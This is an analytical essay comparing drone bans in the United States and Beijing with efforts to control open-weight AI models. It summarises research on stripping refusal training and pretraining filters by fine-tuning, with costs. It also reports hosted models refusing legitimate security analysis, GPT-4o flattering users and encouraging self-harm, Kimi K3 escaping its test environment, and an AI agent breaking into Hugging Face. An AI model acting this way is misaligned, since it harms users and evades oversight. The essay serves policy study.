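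The government has also added exceptions. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on a list vetted by the Pentagon and drones that qualify as American products under federal purchasing rules. The law firm Steptoe reports that these exemptions now run until January 2028, and that a drone must be made in the United States to qualify as American, with more than 65 percent of its component costs coming from domestic parts. In June the FCC exempted toy drones that weigh less than 150 grams and have no camera or satellite positioning. The Pentagon or DHS can also clear individual models, but applicants must submit a plan for moving production to the United States.

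Software updates needed a separate exception. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, says even minor changes to a device often require a new approval, which listed equipment can't get. Steptoe says the FCC has allowed updates for approved drones until at least January 2029. If that permission ended, DJI might be unable to correct a faulty Remote ID signal on drones Americans already own. A ban meant to reduce dependence on DJI would then also make it harder for the company to help enforce flight rules.

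Nobody seems to have measured what the restrictions have done to American prices or stocks. In July 2026 the FCC was still asking the public for data on the likely costs of its next step. The Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, complained in January that the listing cut off parts from allied countries as well as from China. Its director, Lisa Ellman, had said two months earlier that American companies wanted to stop using Chinese parts but needed time. The FCC replies that American drone makers have since raised billions of dollars. Much of that money is for delivery, police and military drones, so it doesn't show that hobbyists will soon have an American equivalent of a $300 DJI drone.

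### Familiar drones under unfamiliar names

Some products on the American market appear to be DJI drones with another company's name on them. Most of the evidence comes from outside the government. Konrad Iturbe, a security researcher, built an automated system to search for devices that use a proprietary radio protocol found in equipment the FCC later listed. DroneXL wrote about his results in September 2025, and the FCC says this research helped start its investigations.

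The FCC's *Seek Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) sets out the case against several companies. In the table, a "named company" is one that the defence law lists.

| Company | Product | Evidence the FCC cites |
|---|---|---|
| SZ Knowact | Skyrover X1 | Resembles the DJI Mini 4 Pro and has a similar radio design |
| Cogito Tech | Specta Air | A teardown found strong similarities to the DJI Air 3 |
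| Skyhigh Tech | Talos T60X farm drone | Antenna diagrams in its approval file carry a named company's branding |
| Lyno Dynamics | LD220 remote controller | Its approval file also carries a named company's branding |
| Spatial Hover | Remote controller | An antenna specification refers to a named company |

The approval files are the strongest evidence, because the companies submitted them themselves. Other evidence in the case comes from Reddit comments and Facebook videos. Similar components could also come from a shared supplier or a licensing deal, although the FCC argues that the listing would cover a licensee too.

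### Eight penalties for failing to answer

On 10 July 2026 the FCC proposed fining eight companies $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total (Pillsbury 2026). The eight were the five in the table plus Fikaxo, WaveGo and Xtra. The FCC accused them of failing to answer letters about whether they had sold listed equipment. McNabb (2026) stresses that the FCC did not find that any of them had sold barred products. DroneXL (2026) also calls the offence procedural, though it considers the companies part of a "shell-company pipeline".

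In its case against Skyhigh Tech, the FCC sent the company questions by email and certified mail on 8 May and gave it 14 days to reply, according to the agency's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026). The FCC sent a reminder on 29 May and allowed another seven days. It had proof that both letters arrived, but Skyhigh did not answer, so the FCC did not know how many drones the company had sold or when.

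The $25,000 penalty for not answering the FCC is small compared with the possible sales. It is about the price of 33 DJI Mini 4 Pro drones, which Engadget lists at $759 each. A company with something to hide might choose to pay that to keep its sales records private. The FCC also suspended the codes that the eight companies use to get equipment approved, which could cost them more.

At least one company, Spatial Hover, went on ignoring the FCC. The agency's *Forfeiture Order* (2026), issued on 31 August, made the company's penalty final after it failed to contest the charge. That was 115 days after the first letter, quick by the standards of the FAA's drone cases. The company then had 30 days to pay before the FCC could refer the debt to the Justice Department.

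Proving that a drone is a relabelled DJI model would not automatically stop its sale. Skyhigh received its approvals in April 2025, eight months before the listing, and the listing did not affect earlier approvals. In October 2025, the FCC had created a procedure for blocking further imports and sales of equipment it had already approved. On 17 July 2026, it proposed to use that procedure against the eight companies and XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones. Under the proposal, people who had already bought the products could keep using them. The proposal did not cover DJI's own approved models, so shops could have kept selling a drone under DJI's name after sales of the relabelled version were blocked.

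The FCC expected little economic harm because none of the nine companies appears in major market rankings. But the ranking it cites as an example dates from August 2023, about 20 months before Skyhigh received its approvals. Almost any result would count in the proposal's favour under the FCC's reasoning, because it also argued that if the proposal noticeably reduced supply, the shortage would encourage investment in American factories.

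XAG's case shows how hard it can be to investigate a foreign manufacturer. The company asked for 60 more days to answer two questions, saying that Chinese export controls might forbid it to reply. The FCC holds that foreign law is no excuse. Although the agency can keep XAG's products out of American shops, it can't search a factory in Guangdong for the missing records.

The December listing has also faced a legal challenge inside the agency. In April 2026, the Pentagon opposed a petition for reconsideration, apparently of the drone listing.

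### How Beijing moved from registration to a ban on possession

Beijing began by restricting drone sales and flights. China Daily's *Beijing approves new drone regulations, according to municipal legislature* (2026) reports that the city's lawmakers approved the first rules in March, which require permission for every outdoor flight. From 1 May, shops could no longer sell or rent out drones. Owners had three months to register theirs with the police under their real names. Caixin's *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1* (2026) describes the city as the first in China to go this far. Registered owners could keep their drones.

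Drone registration in Beijing closed on 31 July, and on 13 September the city published stricter rules. Since 15 November it has been illegal to possess or store a drone anywhere in Beijing, or to carry one into the city. The ban covers about 16,400 square kilometres (6,300 square miles), including the countryside around the city, according to the Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026).

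News reports mention a fatal crash in June as background to the ban. ABC News' *Beijing bans drone possession in the city* (2026) reports that a small aircraft hit a skyscraper, killing its pilot and injuring 13 other people. A ban on drones would not have prevented the crash, because the aircraft had a pilot on board. The crash may have made officials more anxious about the capital's airspace, but the reason they gave for the ban was the city's general security.

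The ban also covers core components, which makes it harder to keep a drone in pieces or build one at home. LatestLY reports that the May rules listed 17 of these components. Sellers outside Beijing may not supply customers in the city. Radar Digital's *Beijing bans drone possession and restricts online sales* (2026) reports fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,900) for online shopping platforms. Individuals face confiscation and fines of 500 to 5,000 yuan ($75 to $745), and organisations can pay ten times as much.

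Some organisations can still fly drones, but hobbyists have no similar exception, even with a clean record. China Daily's *Beijing tightens citywide drone restrictions* (2026) lists counterterrorism, policing, disaster relief, major events, teaching, research and manufacturing among the exceptions. The organisations must name someone responsible for their drones and set up a safety system.

### What lawful owners lost

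Owners could take their drones out of Beijing, mail them elsewhere for free, or hand them in for money. *北京市11月起禁个人持有无人机* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes the payments. An approved buyer paid the drone's second-hand value, and the city added 30 percent, up to 3,000 yuan (about $450). Owners who scrapped a drone received at most 200 yuan. The city halved its contribution for anyone who waited until early November.

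Suppose a resident paid 5,000 yuan for a drone now worth 2,000 second-hand. Selling it would bring in 2,600 yuan in October or 2,300 in early November. The resident would lose about half the purchase price, although some of that loss would come from ordinary wear and age. The 3,000-yuan limit affected only drones worth more than 10,000 yuan second-hand, such as professional camera models.

The second-hand value was therefore the most important part of the deal, and it probably fell when thousands of owners had to sell at once. 台灣大紀元's *北京全域禁無人機 回收價如「賣破爛」* (2026) reports that some owners complained the official prices were like scrap prices. The outlet is the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times, which is hostile to the Chinese government, so the complaints it chose may not be typical. No payment could compensate people for losing the hobby. They can keep a drone with relatives in another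 province, but have to travel there to fly it.

The city paid only for drones that individuals had registered with the police. This rewarded people who had followed the May rules, but by registering they had also told the police where their drones were. Owners who had not registered received nothing and were much harder to find.

### What less than three weeks of enforcement can show

Police have publicised a few early cases. *多人违规携无人机进京被查处 北京警方发布重要提示* (每经网, 2026) carries a state television report that officers caught three drivers with drones at checkpoints on roads into Beijing. On 21 November, officers at another checkpoint caught two people who had hidden several drones. All five people knew about the ban, and police fined them and confiscated the drones.

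These cases show that checkpoints catch some offenders and that the ban has not deterred everyone, but they don't show how many people comply. Police probably chose them as warnings, and all five people were bringing drones in from outside, so the cases provide no evidence about drones already in Beijing homes. The announcement gave no figures for drones that residents had sold, mailed elsewhere or kept.

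A useful first measure would compare the number of drones registered by 31 July with the number police could later account for, though it would miss drones whose owners never registered. Counts of illegal flights would take longer to show the possession ban's effect. People fly less in winter, and Beijing had already required permission for every outdoor flight since May, so a low count in November could reflect the weather or the earlier rules as much as the ban.

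The ban can also affect people who do not intend to fly a drone in Beijing. Police warn that it applies to parcels and to travellers just passing through by car, train or coach. A photographer changing trains there on the way to another province could lose a drone that is legal both where the journey starts and where it ends.

### Registration and activation in the rest of China

Elsewhere in China, people can still own drones if they register them. Two compulsory national standards took effect on 1 May 2026, the same day as Beijing's sales ban. Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025) says one covers real-name registration and the other how a drone identifies itself in flight.

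China's registration standard governs how manufacturers' systems exchange data with the government register when an owner registers and activates a drone, according to *民航局发布两项无人机强制性国家标准* on 环球网, a Chinese state-run news site. This exchange makes possible the kind of software lock that an American review panel suggested and the FAA declined to adopt. China had more than 2 million registered drones in 2024. Like the American count, that figure leaves out unregistered drones.

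China's identification rules also demand more than Remote ID does. Liang Feng told the newspaper 齐鲁晚报 (2025) that there are two methods of identification, a radio broadcast and a connection through the manufacturer's servers to the aviation authority. The second is much like the internet requirement that the FAA dropped. Owners of older Chinese drones must add an identification module by the end of a transition period or stop flying them. American owners often failed to add one.

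Software controls had not stopped determined Chinese operators before the standards arrived. 齐鲁晚报 reports a blogger's claim that people had flown drones at close to 10,000 metres, near airline routes. Some had apparently forged DJI permits to fly above the normal height limit. Their permits had different dates but the same tracking code, and DJI said each genuine permit has its own.

### How the two bans compare

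| Test | American approval ban | Beijing's possession ban |
|---|---|---|
| Drones already in circulation | Owners keep them, and approved models stay on sale | Owners had to remove, sell or scrap them |
| Substitutes and home-building | Relabelled drones, American models and generic parts | Hidden drones and parts without a core component |
| Cost to lawful users | Fewer new models; effect on prices unknown | Loss of the hobby in the city and part of the drone's value |
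| State power required | Control of approvals and imports, and answers from companies | A police register, road checkpoints, inspections and control of sellers |

Beijing has the stronger policy on the first test. It gave owners two months to get rid of every drone, although only a count of the drones handed over could show how many owners complied. The American fleet may shrink very little as long as shops can restock approved models, as in the top row of the earlier calculation. The American listing should have more effect as those models age and manufacturers stop making them.

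Both bans are less effective because people can build their own drones. Gates reproduces figures from Dedrone, a company that sells detection equipment, for drones it detected in Europe, the Middle East and Asia in 2025. Do-it-yourself models made up 9.8 percent and DJI models 83 percent. Those regions include countries at war, where home-built drones are common, so the home-built share may be lower in a peaceful city. Still, an attacker needs only one drone, and the figures show that building drones from ordinary parts is an established practice.

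Beijing's size gives it some protection against people who keep a drone just outside the city. A circle with the same area would have a radius of about 72 kilometres, well beyond the range of a small consumer drone, though the city centre is closer to some edges than others. If a ban covered only a few central streets, people could easily keep drones close enough to fly them in.

The American and Beijing restrictions burden different people. An American roof inspector can still buy an approved drone, perhaps with less choice each year, while a wedding photographer has to stop using drones in Beijing altogether. Since most offenders elsewhere have been careless and most drone flights do no harm, Beijing prevents many harmless flights for each dangerous one it stops. That may be acceptable to a government guarding its leaders, but it would be much harder to justify across a country where farmers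 and surveyors depend on drones.

Few democracies could copy Beijing's methods. American cities have no checkpoints at their boundaries, and police there generally need a warrant to search a home. The FCC's powers are much weaker, and companies with American addresses ignored its letters for months. Beijing's approach may also make registration harder in other Chinese cities, where owners now have a reason to hesitate before giving police their names. Beijing residents registered on the understanding that they could keep their drones, but six weeks after registration closed, the city told them to get rid of the drones.

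## How far does the drone comparison hold for AI models?

Consumer drones are harder to control than AI models that people use through a company's service, but easier than models people have downloaded. A downloaded model costs almost nothing to copy and can run in another country, far from anyone it harms. But few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and the largest models need costly hardware to run.

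### The differences one by one

Published work on AI seldom compares it to drones, so the last column of the table is an inference from the drone record, not a finding about AI.

| Property | Consumer drone | Downloaded AI model | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | About $300 for a basic model | Almost nothing beyond storage | Harder for AI |
| Original suppliers | One company makes most of them | Few can train a leading model, but anyone can pass on a copy | Easier before release, harder afterwards |
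| Physical presence | Must fly near its target | Can run in another country | Harder for AI |
| Visible emissions | Radio signals, noise and a radar echo | Electricity use and whatever the user does with the output | Harder for AI |
| Wear and replacement | Breaks, crashes or gets lost | The file does not wear out, though better models overtake it | Harder for AI |
| Software updates | Reach owners who install them | The holder can ignore them indefinitely | Harder for AI |
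| Hardware needed | A controller and a phone | A laptop for small models, a cluster of special chips for the largest | Easier for the largest models |
| Harm from one misuse | Usually none, at worst an air crash or an attack on a crowd | Usually little, but possibly very great | A few failures may matter more for AI |

Location may be the most important difference. A drone has to fly to the stadium or prison, so police know where to put their sensors, and they can seize the drone when it arrives. Someone with a downloaded model can use it to write fraudulent emails at home on another continent. The emails may still lead investigators to the sender, but the developer can't help them much. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source.

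Copying also weakens bans on supply. In the earlier example, a complete ban on new drones halved the fleet in about three years as old ones dropped out of use. Model files don't wear out, so a ban on new releases would leave every existing copy usable. Most people would move to better models if they could get them, but an old model can still do whatever it could at release. Its power to cause harm falls only if defences against it improve, such as when companies fix the software flaws it can exploit.

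Hobbyists can build a drone from ordinary parts, but training a leading AI model costs far more than they can afford. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters, and China about 15 percent. Governments can therefore identify most of the organisations able to train such a model, but this helps them regulate it only until the developer releases it. By 2025, according to Gomes, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and users were increasingly publishing their own adaptations.

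### How much hardware does a large model need?

Hardware limits the use of large models such as Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for a production service.

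One person running a model needs much less computing power than a company serving many customers. According to AMD, a chipmaker, Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only about 103 billion, or 3.7 percent, for each token (a word or part of a word). The machine must store all the parameters, but it does far less calculation than if it used them all for each token. Spheron, which rents out computing power, lists suitable hardware for a compact version of the model at $46.72 an hour. A full day would cost about $1,120, less than the price of four entry-level drones.

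A cloud company can check who is renting its hardware and refuse to serve them, but people who own their hardware avoid that check. A user's post on Hugging Face, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes running Kimi K3 on second-hand servers instead of a cluster costing more than $100,000. That would probably be slow, but someone with a single harmful task might not mind waiting.

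*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and adapting them takes money and expertise. The rental price suggests that expertise may be the greater obstacle for a short job. Hardware is hardly a barrier to using smaller models, since free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run them on ordinary computers.

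### What a supplier can do with hosted AI

Most of the disadvantages in the table disappear when a company hosts the model, keeping it on its own servers and taking users' requests over the internet. The company can identify its customers, log or block their requests, close their accounts, and change the model for everyone at once.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

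DJI's control over its drones fell between a developer's control over a hosted model and its control over an open-weight one. Many owners could decline or undo DJI's updates, while users of a hosted model have no old version to keep.

An open-weight model can also be hosted, because any company with enough hardware can download it and sell access. That company can refuse or cut off customers, but they can go to another host or download the model themselves. Neither option exists if the developer has never released the weights.

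Hosting also lets a government control every user's access through one company, but the controls are sometimes too broad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes a June 2026 directive in which the American government ordered the developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that the episode damaged trust among users around the world. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

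Hosted models can also refuse legitimate users, much as DJI's blocks stopped pilots who had permission to fly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems by an AI agent that year. The company tried to use hosted models to analyse the attack, but they refused requests that contained the attacker's real commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model running on its own machines. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model ready for work they refuse.

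The attacker in that case was mainly an internal OpenAI research model, which the public could not download. A company can restrict who uses a model without controlling what the model does.

### Why the mix of careless and determined users matters

People who misuse AI vary in much the same way as drone operators do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. A safeguard that stops only careless users may be good enough, depending on how much harm the others can do.

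Two hypothetical cases show why. In both, people commit 10,000 careless breaches and 100 deliberate ones a year. A safeguard stops 95 percent of the careless breaches and none of the deliberate ones. The expected harm is:

expected harm = C(1 − a)h + D(1 − b)H

C and D are the numbers of careless and deliberate breaches, a and b are the shares that the safeguard stops, and h and H are the average harm from each kind. The two cases differ only in H:

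| | Case A: limited harm | Case B: possible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a careless breach (h) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm from a deliberate breach (H) | $1,000 | $10 million, from a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion |
| Yearly harm without the safeguard | $10.1 million | $1,010 million |
| Yearly harm with it | $0.6 million | $1,000.5 million |
| Reduction | 94% | 0.9% |

The safeguard prevents 9,500 breaches in each case, so it would look equally successful in a count of breaches. But in case B, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still 9.5 percent each year, or 63 percent over ten years, if the breaches are independent. A safeguard that stopped only a tenth of the deliberate breaches and none of the careless ones would prevent $100 million of expected harm in case B, about ten times the $9.5 million that this safeguard prevents.

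Most drone breaches belong in case A, although a plot to fly explosives over a crowd belongs in case B. Drones also differ from AI in what a careless person can do. A chatbot user is unlikely to make a biological weapon by accident, but a tourist can accidentally fly a drone into an airliner. Keeping tourists away from runways therefore prevents some of the worst outcomes as well as the minor ones.

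AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make that distinction less reliable. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that cybersecurity researchers reported Kimi K3 escaping from its test environment, though it did not intrude on anyone else's site. A careless user of such an agent could cause unintended harm.

Determined people can also make evasion easier for careless ones. One person can remove an AI model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models in this way. If a fifth of the careless users in the example switched to such a copy, the safeguard would stop 95 percent of the remaining 8,000 breaches, or 76 percent of the original total.

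The weight case B deserves depends on whether a catastrophe is possible, and the 1 in 1,000 chance is invented. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats a takeover by open models as less of a concern because the best closed models are about six months ahead, which would leave time to notice a danger and prepare. That time helps only if somebody acts on the warning, and preparing a defence may take longer than six months.

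### Which comparisons have other writers used?

The most direct published comparison with drones is in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DJI then had about 70 percent of the global consumer drone market, and the report argued that this concentration made drone hardware easier to understand and govern than AI software. It suggested requiring manufacturers to make their products harder to tamper with, and compared limits on drone sales with limits on guns and on ingredients for illegal drugs.

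The report also said the market might become less concentrated, which would make manufacturers a less useful point of control. DJI still dominates, but its flight blocks did not stay in place, which shows that even in a concentrated market someone has to impose controls.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that private regulators compete under government oversight, and suggests trying this first on AI systems in commercial drones because that field had few existing rules. The proposal doesn't depend on drones and AI models being alike, so the drone record provides little evidence about whether it would work.

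Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, resembles model weights more closely than drones do because people can copy it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reviews the American export controls on strong encryption, which the government largely dismantled in the late 1990s. The controls probably slowed its spread around the world, but motivated users still obtained it. They may also have cost American software companies sales, and the weak versions made for export left security flaws that lasted for years.

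Vermeer therefore warns against relying heavily on controlling model weights, but notes that AI may pose greater security risks than encryption. Greater risk is a stronger reason to try to control the weights, but it doesn't make them easier to control. Gomes also thinks weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" (the machines that enrich uranium), and would place controls on the chips that run the models.

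Writers disagree about what firearms imply for AI models. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some people ignore the law. A ban on dangerous models would push them underground, where ordinary companies and users would be less likely to go. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* argues, in effect, that 3D-printed guns show why action against large producers cannot contain a technology forever.

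These arguments mostly concern different people, since bans can deter ordinary buyers without stopping everyone who is determined. Guns are more like drones than like models, because even a printed gun is a separate object that somebody has to make and carry. Pirated films are closer to models in how people copy them, but each illegal copy does limited harm. Copyright owners can therefore live with a ban that many people evade, as in case A, but such a ban offers little reassurance if one copy of a model could help cause a catastrophe.

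### Objections to reasoning from analogy

Every comparison draws attention to some features of AI and away from others. *AI is Like…*, a review from the legal research institute LawAI, collects 55 analogies for AI and warns that choosing one can hide the alternatives. An analogy may also miss an important feature or suggest one that AI does not have. The review cites a 2011 experiment in which people were more likely to favour tougher policing when they read about crime as a "beast", and gave more weight to public health measures when they read about it as a "virus". Policing was still the more popular response in both groups.

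The review also gives an example from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders because they can fix it. Openness may help less with AI if the weakness is in society, such as people's readiness to believe a fake video, because no software update can fix that.

Comparing AI with drones could mislead policymakers by encouraging them to look for one manufacturer and one operator. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models that people modify and redistribute many times, often in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for a harm. The comparison also gives little sense of what people gain from open models. For instance, outside researchers studied the safety of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because they could download it.

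Even open-source software, a closer comparison than drones, can be a poor guide to AI models. According to another Lawfare article, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defended open models by comparing them with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. In the Wisconsin Law Review, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) go beyond that comparison and treat computing power, data, source code, model weights and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) as separate components of AI. A developer can release one of these and keep another private, so a regulator can't tell from the word "open" alone what people can do with a model.

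Using several comparisons reduces the risk of being misled by any one of them, but does not remove it. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals as templates for regulating the use of AI, and finds none of them complete. It finds the closest fit in the "know your customer" checks that banks and other regulated intermediaries carry out. Those checks work for hosted models but not for models people run on their own computers, where there is no intermediary to carry them out.

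The drone record is probably most useful for predicting how people respond to rules, because drone owners and AI users are both ordinary people who skip paperwork and look for easy workarounds. It is much less useful for predicting how well a technical safeguard will hold. Researchers can test that directly on AI models, and their results should count for more than any inference from drones.

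## Do built-in safeguards and identity marks survive on open-weight AI models?

No safeguard that researchers have built into an open-weight model has survived every attempt to remove it. Some take much more work to undo than others, and the most durable ones involve leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Marks that identify a model or its output are also fragile, because the person running the model can often switch them off or weaken them with further training.

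### What refusal training does

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. From this text, the model learns chemistry, programming and much else, some of it dangerous. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. This refusal training makes the model likely to decline such requests, but most of what it learned in pretraining remains in its parameters.

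Anyone who has the weights can train the model further (fine-tuning) and make refusals unlikely again. Some developers also supply a separate program that checks requests and answers. Casper and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can easily disable this program, much as some drone owners replaced DJI's software.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. For each model, they reported the highest score from any alteration that preserved at least 90 percent of its original score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74. Most were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but early trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar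 results.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. On one of Meta's Llama models, the average score was 0.35 after such fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork can therefore damage the safeguards by accident. By contrast, ordinary flying did not weaken the blocks on DJI's drones.

Refusal training still works against careless users who run a model unmodified. It also blocks some legitimate requests, such as those from security staff analysing an attack.

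### Training a model to resist alteration

One response is to make the safeguard itself harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that rehearses the attack during training:

1. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful material, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how much harmful ability the copy has gained.
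3. The developer adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. The developer also trains the original on ordinary material to preserve its other skills, and repeats the cycle with different attacks.

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that TAR struggled against attacks other than those its developers had tested, and that it made the model less fluent. The gap between developers' tests and outside ones is common. Casper and colleagues note that papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold out for only several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters, made after the model has processed a small batch of text.)

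Newer tests have also found weaknesses in TAR. Hossain and colleagues tested a model released by TAR's developers and found that its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the undefended version's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, down from 0.45. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format. The researchers also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models, and none of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

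Some defences did better against a weaker attack. When the researchers limited the training and mixed in only a little harmful material, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for both defences they examined this way, whatever the settings. These defences could therefore help against people who alter a model carelessly or give up after one try, but they barely slow someone who keeps trying.

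### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also filter the training data to try to keep the model from learning dangerous facts. This is more like selling a drone whose motors are too weak to lift a parcel, while refusal training resembles geofencing, which restrains a drone that could otherwise make the flight.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch to test this idea. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. One model received all the text, and the others received versions from which the researchers had removed material related to biological threats. They built the filter in two stages:

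- A program searched every document for terms typical of papers on the subject. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need any further check.
- A small AI model read the remaining documents and judged whether they really concerned the subject.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. Many of these documents were harmless. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. On one version of a biothreat knowledge test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

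The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models showed substantial resistance in tests of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those defences.

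Filtering failed when the user supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about unfamiliar text. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, stopped it from using the summary. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

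This weakness may matter less than it seems because, as O'Brien and colleagues observe, someone who can easily look up a dangerous fact doesn't need the model to find it. But the model could still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining information from several, and their multiple-choice questions did not measure that.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of earlier defences, but it is not expensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing time to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable training text.

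Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents, part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on similar material and would need expert help. Genuinely dangerous material could be even harder to assemble.

But only one person has to pay. Suppose someone spends $50,000 on data and training, then publishes the altered model, and 10,000 people download it. That is $5 per user, and the people who download it need no skill.

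Maiwald and colleagues also tested a case in which the data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Some developers leave viruses out of the training data so that the models are less useful for designing dangerous ones. The researchers trained their own models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but barely changed their predictions for other proteins.

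They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, most of which are public. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance took at most 20 hours on one high-end chip, or about $80. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already warned that people might recover filtered abilities in biology models this way. The low cost also helps lawful users, such as vaccine laboratories, restore the lost performance.

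The cost of restoring a model grew roughly in proportion to its size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that continued, a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000 to restore, but nobody has tested this. The largest open-weight models are far bigger than any in these experiments. Kimi K3, for example, has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

### Can better filtering raise the cost?

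A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the computing power.

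The token filter slightly reduced the model's score in biology, which overlaps with medicine, but not in other subjects. It also made refusals easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further. They removed medical documents from the training text and then used some of them in reverse. Every 50 steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting those documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results for their largest models, with about a billion parameters, were:

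| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then "unlearning" after pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 times |

A token is about three-quarters of a word, so about 75,000 words of text, the length of a novel, were enough to defeat the weakest defence in the table. The strongest took about 1.6 million words, a large improvement but still only 0.01 percent of the text used to train the model. Suppression had little effect on general performance, though it made the model somewhat worse at biology.

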